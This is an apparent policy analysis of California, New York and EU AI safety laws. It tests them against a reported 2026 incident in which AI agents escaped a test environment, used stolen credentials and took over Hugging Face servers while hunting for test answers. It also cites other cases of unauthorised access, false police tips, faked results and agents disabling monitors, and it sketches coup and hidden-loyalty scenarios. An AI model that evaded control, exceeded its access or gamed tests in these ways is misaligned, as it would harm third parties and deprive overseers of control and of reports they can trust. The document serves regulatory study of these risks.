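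Even a mandatory report would have given the state very little information. SB 53 requires it to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more, but it also chose the limits of those disclosures. It asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune, and Mission Local reports that the two organizations agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. A legal duty would help most on those questions, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to answer them.

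### The same facts under SB 1047 and New York's first text

Wiener argued that SB 1047 had "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill" and so would have covered the intrusion. The bill's reporting rule supports him. It would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways. The intrusion fits two of them, because the agents acted autonomously in a way no user had requested and OpenAI's technical controls failed badly.

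It is less certain whether the intrusion increased the risk of a critical harm. A strict reading of that phrase requires the incident itself to make a disaster more likely, not just reveal an existing danger. Hundreds of unsupervised agents held stolen credentials and controlled another company's servers for several days, so the risk was probably higher while they were active. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were looking for test answers and that any harm fell far short of the bill's threshold.

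SB 1047's 72-hour reporting period also began when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. It would have ended on 23 July at the latest, three days after OpenAI realised the link to Hugging Face. The attorney general might have argued that it began in late May, when staff first saw an agent on the internet without permission. This would have been hard to argue, since one agent's unauthorised connection is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe, but a report then would have given the state about six weeks' warning.

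Wiener's other pathways are less direct. SB 1047's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, so the bill would not have prohibited the test outright. The attorney general could have sought a fine if OpenAI had breached another duty, such as taking reasonable care, and the breach had led to theft from Hugging Face. Wiener's claim therefore holds fairly well for reporting, but for penalties it depends on how a court would have judged OpenAI's precautions.

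New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it, would have covered the intrusion more easily. It had nearly the same list of events and the same 72-hour reporting deadline, but an event only had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which an intrusion can do without itself increasing the risk. OpenAI's "warning shot" remark would probably have been enough evidence, if the models counted as developed, deployed or operating in New York.

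### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cyberattacks as such, but the intrusion might qualify if the agents took personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

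The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more helpful because it sets a deadline for each kind of incident: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Breaches include cyberattacks and models copying themselves to outside systems, so the five-day deadline would have applied and OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July. A signatory could still argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also leads to one of the harms listed in the Act.

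OpenAI could also have cited the Act's exclusion for research models, since it never intended to release the model that led the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI described only the lead model as pre-release. In any case, the Commission couldn't yet fine OpenAI in July.

| Rule | What makes an incident reportable | Deadline | Does it cover the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Injury, catastrophe, or deception that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | No, according to the state; arguable since the August reports |
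| SB 1047, final version | Events such as autonomous conduct or failed controls that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably |
| RAISE Act, first version | Similar events that provide evidence of increased risk | 72 hours | Very probably |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, or a breach of rights obligations | Without undue delay | Arguable |
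| Code of Practice | Serious harm as in the Act, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a breach | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Any loss of control, among other incidents | 72 hours | Probably |

New York's first text covers the intrusion most easily because it required companies to report warning signs as well as injuries. It also set a higher harm threshold than SB 1047 and SB 53 did, so the differences between the laws have little to do with how large a catastrophe each legislature feared.

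### How far the case supports the drafters' scenario

The intrusion shows that a definition of AI danger should include evasion of control. A trade group dismissed this risk in 2025 as "highly abstract", and a year later it happened to a real company. The intrusion took place before the model's release, a period that SB 1047's early duties covered but that a ban on releasing dangerous models does not.

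The intrusion provides little evidence about how likely such an escape is to kill more than 50 people. OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had switched off safeguards, and the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. A model with the same skills and a different goal could do far more damage, but the incident provides no evidence that such a model exists. It also doesn't show what the laws' drafters expected. They wrote about deception and mass casualties, while the first incident involved many agents cheating on a test.

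Other disclosures make the intrusion harder to treat as an isolated accident. Anthropic and Meta reported within days that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit against five AI companies, cites press reports of further cases, including an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

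None of these incidents is known to have caused an injury, so SB 53's loss-of-control category excludes them all. The false tip in Philadelphia, which ABC News attributed to an Anthropic model, concerned an unsolved murder. If officers had acted on it and hurt someone during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report the incident, even though the model would have done the same thing.

Incident counts alone don't show how common the problem is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures cover different things, and neither includes the total number of tasks. Eighty losses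 of control in 10,000 test runs would be alarming, but eighty in ten million would suggest that the controls usually work. Companies that look harder will also find more incidents, so a high count may partly reflect diligence.

A broader reporting rule could produce those totals. Officials might be able to cope with the added reports, despite the usual worry that trivial ones would overwhelm them. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations whose security its models had bypassed or whose services they had affected. A state office could read 100 short reports, but it would need a higher reporting threshold if companies are now investigating thousands of events, as the private lawsuit alleges.

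### OpenAI's proposal and Newsom's order

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had declined to support before Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential information. Developers would also have to protect their internal systems better throughout development.

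This would fill the most obvious gap, because the definition covers the Hugging Face intrusion and doesn't depend on injuries. But it is rather too narrow, and would not cover an agent that disabled its developer's monitoring, since no third party is involved. Nor would it cover one that shut down a hospital's website without reading any private data, or one that sent police a false tip. OpenAI's own notices in September were broader and included cases where models might have made an online service unavailable.

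Nathan Calvin, whose group had backed SB 1047, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Others suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argued in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the cost of constant monitoring would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought such safeguards might be necessary. The objection is strongest against new security requirements. Reporting a break-in would add very little to the large sum a small laboratory already spends on computing to train a frontier model.

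California's legislative session was almost over when OpenAI made its request, and Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. A governor can't rewrite a statute by order, so changing the four categories of critical safety incident requires a new law.

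### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, served a subpoena around the start of October and sued the company on 16 November. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials ask a court to end a condition that endangers the public. Neither law mentions AI or sets a minimum number of casualties.

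Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, ignoring or missing signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and refusing to give investigators details of other incidents. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. His threat model is closer to an industrial accident caused by the carelessness of the people who ran the test.

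OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published detailed reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is common, that could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry at the time, but it wouldn't excuse handling the problem badly.

The nuisance claim may be the harder one to prove, because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the main victim here was one company. The state argues that anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. It is therefore asking a court to act on a forecast, much as a catastrophe law would.

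The suit seeks changes to OpenAI's practices, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Boone adds that Bonta wants the company to give up profits from the risky conduct. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $1.75 million if the court counted one violation for each of the 700 attacking agents, or $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million customers who had read a misleading promise about safety.

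Smalley and Boone describe claims about deception and unsafe testing, and neither mentions a breach of SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the ban on unlawful practices lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. The law's reporting rule would be a weak basis after the Office of Emergency Services said the rule didn't apply. Two of its other duties fit the allegations better. Large developers must follow their published safety plans, and they may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. OpenAI could defend a statement as reasonable and made in good faith. It could also argue that a promise about securing its test environment didn't concern catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide whether escaped agents that hurt nobody had posed such a risk.

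## What companies have assessed and published under these laws

How much SB 53's duty to follow a published safety plan demands of a company depends on what the company put in the plan. The relevant section of the law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires large developers to produce three kinds of document:

- a public framework on ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and uses outside evaluators
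- a public transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, with summaries of the risk assessments and their results
- a summary for the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models

Companies may redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

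### How developers set the weight of each scenario

None of the ten topics mentions biological weapons or AI-enabled hacking, and only the one on internal use mentions a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Otherwise, a developer has to describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk in general. A company could run forty tests of a model's knowledge of pathogens, ask one engineer whether the model seems controllable, and still comply with SB 53, as long as it described this approach honestly and followed it. The imbalance wouldn't violate the transparency report requirement either, because the report has to summarise only the assessments that the company's own framework calls for.

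Promising more also exposes a company to more legal risk. If it commits to a difficult test for loss of control and then skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty, whereas a competitor that never promised the test would break no commitment by skipping it.

Thresholds create a similar pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result, but a company that sets its own thresholds under SB 53 has the same incentive to conclude that its model falls below them.

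### Loss of control in the published frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. Its four risk categories are the Code's four compulsory ones, so it covers attacks that hackers direct with a model's help, which SB 53's definition of catastrophe omits. Because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework, California could arguably enforce a promise OpenAI made mainly for Europe. OpenAI's example of severe harm, more than 50 "fatalities", is narrower than SB 53's wording, which also counts serious injuries.

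OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The cyber tiers range from helping with known methods of attack to independently finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems. For weapons, the second tier is giving a novice meaningful help to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI concentrates its weapons testing on biological and chemical threats, and writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

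The tiers for loss of control describe how independently a model can work and how well it can hide what it is doing. At the third tier, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself, and warns that they may change substantially. It gives no such warning about the cyber and weapons tiers. It has no tiers for manipulation, which it thinks companies can address better by monitoring how people use a released model.

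Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic writes that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, with a tier system for these categories. The announcement doesn't mention manipulation, which Anthropic has to assess as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice.

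Anthropic keeps this legal framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy that Karnofsky helped design. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, calls the legal framework "significantly thinner" and objects that its tiers trigger no binding safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. If that commitment had been part of the legal framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish a justification within 30 days of removing it. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because it bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

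Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) opens as a general safety policy rather than a filing under a particular law, though it uses some of the Code's vocabulary. Google sets "critical" capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Before general release, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

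Google sets only a lower "tracked" level for a model that can hide its actions and get around basic oversight, and that level calls for a risk assessment but no safety case. Its critical levels in this area concern a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research. They partly cover loss of control, because Google expects misalignment to become more dangerous at those levels. But a model that was very good at evading its monitors and only average at research would reach no critical level for loss of control. Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal use of a model that may evade control, while for misuse it requires the extra deployment safeguards only when outsiders get access.

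| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three tiers, mainly for biological and chemical threats | Three tiers | Exploratory, no tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Anthropic, as described in its announcement | Tiers | Tiers | Not mentioned | Tiers, with sabotage as a related risk |
| Google | One critical and one tracked level | One critical level | One critical level, exploratory | One tracked level for stealth; two critical levels for AI research |

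All three companies therefore address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but OpenAI's and Google's thresholds for loss of control are less developed. This may be because the science is less advanced. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists metrics for loss of control among the tools that don't yet exist. A company can measure how much a model helps novices by comparing those who use it with those who don't, but there is no equally obvious way to test whether a model would evade control in a situation nobody has staged. That difficulty justifies calling a threshold provisional, but not leaving out the results of whatever test the company did run.

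A fourth company, SpaceXAI, may not have published enough to compare. It released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project accused it of possibly breaking California law by failing to publish transparency documents.

Developers also have some say in when a new assessment is due. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had done further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report.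 Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog, made its first complaint in February 2026 about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an older safety policy. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

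OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for extended periods, which it called long-range autonomy, and that this model could not. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the policy's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

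OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, since a model that can work alone for only a few minutes has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But the company explained it in the safety report published with the model, when it could have amended the policy beforehand. If a developer can interpret an unclear promise in its own favour on the day it releases a model, the promise gives the public little protection.

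The second complaint came in September, after OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing risk tiers for any of them. It had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that the older policy does not assess loss of control, a danger in the news since the Hugging Face intrusion.

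OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document, the FGF, as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That description is hard to reconcile with the FGF itself, where OpenAI states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's law.

The complaint is weakest on cyber offence. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under the old policy, meaning Astra can carry out advanced attacks by itself, and a reader can infer that this rating roughly matches the new third tier. SB 53 doesn't count manipulation as a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI hadn't promised any tiers for it.

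The Midas Project has a better case on loss of control. OpenAI wrote in May that it was estimating the severity and probability of this risk, and SB 53 requires a transparency report to summarise such assessments and their results. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed Astra this way, and it may have departed from its framework if it made no such assessment. Its best defence is probably that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It could also cite related tests. In Astra's system card, a technical report on the model, OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. But the tests cover only selected settings, and a model can improve on its predecessor and still pose an unacceptable risk.

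Neither complaint is known to have led to a ruling or a penalty. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI over these duties, because SB 53 lets private parties sue only over the treatment of whistleblowers, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. The California Attorney General's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but it was brought under statutes other than SB 53. If the state proved three violations of SB 53, it could collect at most $1 million for each, or $3 million in total, from a company whose valuation Gallagher gives as $730 billion.

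### Who checks the companies' accounts

In August, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her remark suggests that she couldn't tell from the available documents whether companies were complying. It is weak evidence that anyone has broken the law, because she did not accuse a particular company of breaching a particular duty.

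ARI, an advocacy group, predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both of the Midas Project's complaints began in a similar way, with outsiders comparing a company's public documents.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study is more favourable. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law that lets companies design their own practices and empowers government bodies to check their claims. Yet they conclude that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state must decide how much detail to require in company frameworks. Their summary gives advice on implementing the law and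 does not judge which companies have complied. ARI's description of the current state of verification fits the law's text better, since SB 53 gives officials documents that the companies write but no routine power to test the models.

Several of the study's contributors have ties to the organisations it concerns. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the 2025 California report that first proposed "trust but verify". Since finishing their work on the study, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic and Michael Chen to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is now at OpenAI. Two other contributors have joined the funder Coefficient Giving. These ties are a reason to look for confirmation from people with less at stake in the approach. They are not evidence that the findings are wrong, since people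 who understand such a new law are likely to work for the bodies it affects.

California has begun to set up outside checks but has not yet made them compulsory. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further laws, SB 813, which creates government-credentialed auditors that companies may choose to use, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Newsom's September order asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on placing auditors inside companies. On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

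Gallagher argues that audits won't be enough if companies keep writing the rules that auditors apply. In Gallagher's view, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legal framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. In financial auditing, by contrast, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards. Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good argument against writing a fixed list of tests into a statute, but it is less persuasive against requiring companies at least to publish some result for each danger the law names, since they could still choose and improve the tests.

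### What the confidential summaries could change

The summaries on internal use are exempt from California's Public Records Act, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). One reason for secrecy is that a detailed account of how a model got past its monitors could help someone do the same. But because of this secrecy, a company publishing little about loss of control is poor evidence that it tested little for it.

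Suppose two companies each publish one page on the subject. The first has run 2,000 trials on the agents its engineers use and has told the state that the agents disabled a monitor in 20 trials, while the second has run none. The public could not tell the two companies apart. Officials would know more, but they would be relying on the first company's summary of its own tests and might receive nothing from the second, because the law requires only a summary of "any assessment" that exists.

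The same gap affects the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's staff had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May, and OpenAI could have mentioned it in a summary covering the spring. It could also have treated the training runs as development rather than internal use, in which case it may have had nothing to send. The state's testimony in August was about the separate rule on incident reports, so it doesn't show whether officials had received an earlier warning.

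From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised yearly summaries of incident reports. If a model evades oversight inside a laboratory without hurting anyone, that may not count as a reportable incident, so the only official record could be a confidential summary written by the model's developer.

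## Catastrophe scenarios the laws do not reach

Under SB 53, a disaster that kills thousands of people counts as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident in which a frontier model helps with a weapon, commits certain crimes unsupervised or evades control. Many of the disasters researchers worry about would happen in other ways. The EU's definition has no such list, but it covers only dangers specific to the most advanced models.

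*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checked 684 enacted and proposed federal documents against a list of 24 risks. Few mentioned harm from interacting AI agents or the devaluation of human effort, and those that did seldom went into detail. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a pilot study of more than 950 documents, found little on the same two subjects. A related page from MIT also lists the centralization of power among the least covered risks.

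These studies measure what lawmakers write about, but a law can cover a danger without naming it. Hung and colleagues warn that general laws may deal with risks that AI documents leave out. They also used a language model to do the sorting, after comparing it with human reviewers on only six documents. We can learn whether a definition covers a scenario only by testing the scenario against the definition's words.

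### Gradual loss of human influence

Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that about 60% of US GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn wages, and companies make what those people want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can vote, strike or refuse orders.

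If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. Competing states face similar pressure. As wages fall, companies have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. Paying everyone an income from those taxes could make the problem worse, because citizens would then rely for income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. In the most extreme scenario, people can't afford land, energy or food and may die out, even though each AI system did what its owner asked.

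Suppose AI models outbid people for farmland over thirty years and a million people starve. SB 53 would not count these deaths, because they did not arise from a "single incident". Deleting those words would not be enough, because the models did none of the things the law lists. They did not evade control, since their owners were content with them. Some may have acted without meaningful human oversight, but outbidding people for farmland is not murder, assault, extortion or theft.

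In a related account by the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which Kulveit and colleagues summarise, many smaller AI-related harms weaken a society until a single shock makes it collapse. If the shock were a cyberattack that an AI carried out on a neglected power grid without human supervision, SB 53 could cover the attack, but not the years of decline that made it so deadly.

The EU definition fits gradual disempowerment better. Gradual disempowerment would affect "society as a whole" and the EU market, and it would spread through the businesses that build on AI models. But companies could replace many clerks with older models, so the danger may not be specific to the most advanced models, as the definition requires. The Code of Practice's loss-of-control category doesn't clearly apply. It concerns whether people can direct, modify or shut down "a model", and in this scenario they can do that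 with every model they own.

A developer could do little about this danger even if a law named it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of addressing it would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps and to work poorly unless many countries adopt them.

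The scenario may also be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A war or a political backlash could interrupt this process. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. This is convincing for a company with ruthless competitors, but less so for voters, who can ban a practice for every company in their country at once.

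### Ten thousand small thefts

Suppose criminals use unsupervised copies of a frontier model to steal from small businesses. Over a year, the copies take $1 million from each of 10,000 bank accounts, emptying them. The thefts total $10 billion, ten times SB 53's threshold, but each one is only a thousandth of that threshold.

The thefts are the kind of unsupervised crime the law covers, and only the words "single incident" exclude them. A prosecutor could argue that the thefts were one incident because one command started them all. That argument would be plausible if the copies had used the same software flaw on the same night, but much less plausible for a year of separate break-ins.

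Legislators could close this gap by restoring the July 2025 draft's reference to a "scheme, or course of conduct". They could then add up the harms from related crimes without turning every popular product into a catastrophe, because SB 53's list of routes already excludes common faults such as bad medical advice. If one user in 10 million died each year after following a chatbot's bad medical advice, a chatbot with 600 million users would contribute to 60 deaths a year, but those deaths would not count.

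The EU definition has no threshold that would exclude the thefts. They might still fall outside it if an older model could have carried them out just as well, because the danger would not be specific to the frontier. The Code's compulsory category for cyber offence covers "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, so ten thousand simple ones might not qualify either.

### A small group that seizes power

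A coup normally needs the help of many people, any of whom can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. A company executive could build a hidden loyalty into models that the army later buys. Or a small group could keep to itself a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

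Suppose a president loses an election, refuses to leave and holds the capital with AI-controlled drones. If nobody dares to resist, the takeover may cause no deaths or property damage and so fall below SB 53's threshold. If the drones kill 200 protesters, the takeover meets the threshold, but the law's provision on crimes an AI commits without meaningful human oversight probably doesn't apply, because the president is giving the orders.

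A hidden loyalty fits the definition better. If the drones ignored the army because an executive had trained them to obey someone else, they would be evading their user's control. The killings could then meet the definition, but a bloodless coup still would not.

SB 53's exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" could cover preparations for a coup, because a president may lawfully order the army to buy autonomous drones and put them under central command. It wouldn't cover the coup itself, which is illegal. Under the text in AGORA, the law also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore keep the most relevant risks out of the developer's public plan.

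A coup would affect public security and fundamental rights, which are both in the EU definition. The Code also lists concentration of power among the examples that signatories must consider. But the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The drones would be exempt, even if the Act still covered a general-purpose model that the same supplier sold to businesses.

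Legislators could add the unlawful seizure of power to the routes to catastrophe that the laws cover, and require developers to test for hidden loyalties. These changes would help only before a coup, because afterwards the new rulers would control the officials who enforce the law. Rules on how governments buy and command AI would give stronger protection. For example, they could require military systems to refuse illegal orders and several officials to approve the systems' use.

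### Models from several developers

Suppose three electricity suppliers each use a different company's model to buy power. On a freezing night, all three models detect a shortage and rush to buy more than they need. Prices jump, a fourth model disconnects a power station to protect it, and 70 people die in the blackout. Each model followed a sensible strategy for its own customer.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) groups failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The blackout is a case of miscoordination. Hacker and colleagues add that models trained on similar data may all react the same way, which makes an already stressed market less stable.

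SB 53's references to "a frontier developer" and "a frontier model" may not rule out harm involving several of each, because courts often read a singular word as including the plural. SB 53's list of routes to catastrophe is the larger obstacle, because in this scenario no model helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or evaded control. Each developer could also argue that its own model didn't contribute materially, or that nobody could have foreseen how the other models would react.

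The Code of Practice deals with this more directly. The text hosted by the Future of Life Institute lists collusion and "mis-coordination or conflict" with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk. But each signatory assesses its own model. Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for starting from the capabilities of single models, when decades of research on financial crises has focused on how institutions affect one another.

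Adding "alone or in combination with other models" to the EU definition would make the duty clearer. SB 53 would need a new route as well. Under either law, a company would struggle to do the assessment because it can't test its model alongside a competitor's unreleased one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* concludes that researchers still have to work out the specific causal pathways, and that joint evaluations could be hard to coordinate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies coordination gaps that markets and voluntary standards fail to close.

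A public body could run such tests, much as financial regulators test how several banks would cope with the same shock. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) argues that these risks are always specific to a particular field. That is a reason to give the work to specialist regulators, such as an energy authority that already knows how blackouts spread.

### Automated research before any release

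Companies often use models internally before selling them, and may restrict them less than the versions customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal models that refuse fewer requests, can change experimental code and can start training runs. Such a model can help build its successor, which can help build the next one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of having "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

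Suppose a company gives a model this work in early January. By mid-February it has trained three successors, each much better at research than the last. The staff no longer understand how the newest one works, but it does what they ask, and nobody outside the company knows it exists.

SB 53 applies before release because its definition of catastrophic risk covers the development and use of a model. A company must consider whether its newest model could foreseeably cause a catastrophe through one of the listed routes, but rapid research is not one of them, so the company may honestly find no evidence of such a risk. Its public plan must explain how it reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively".

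The company normally sends the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, so all three successors could appear between summaries. Kwon and Casper also warn that a company could dismiss each of many daily changes as too minor to disclose, even if together they made the model far more capable.

The EU's Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, and its definition of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models. It is less clear whether the Act covers purely internal use, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls an open question. Kwon and Casper think the Act usually does apply, because it covers systems put into service for a company's "own use". A recital also treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market.

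Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect the AI Office to receive mainly a general safety framework for an internal model, since the Code requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the company should have to submit the detailed report too.

A clearer definition of "deploy" would solve much of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that several state laws and bills, including Colorado's AI Act of 2024, define the word simply as "use", while SB 53's definition covers only making a model available to a third party. If SB 53 adopted Colorado's wording, a developer would have to produce a transparency report before it started using a new model itself. Legislators could make that report confidential to protect trade secrets, and require another whenever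 a model passed a specified test of research ability.

Officials would still have to trust the company's account. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power plants, where federal inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Doing the same for AI laboratories would require a law that created an inspectorate and paid for its staff.

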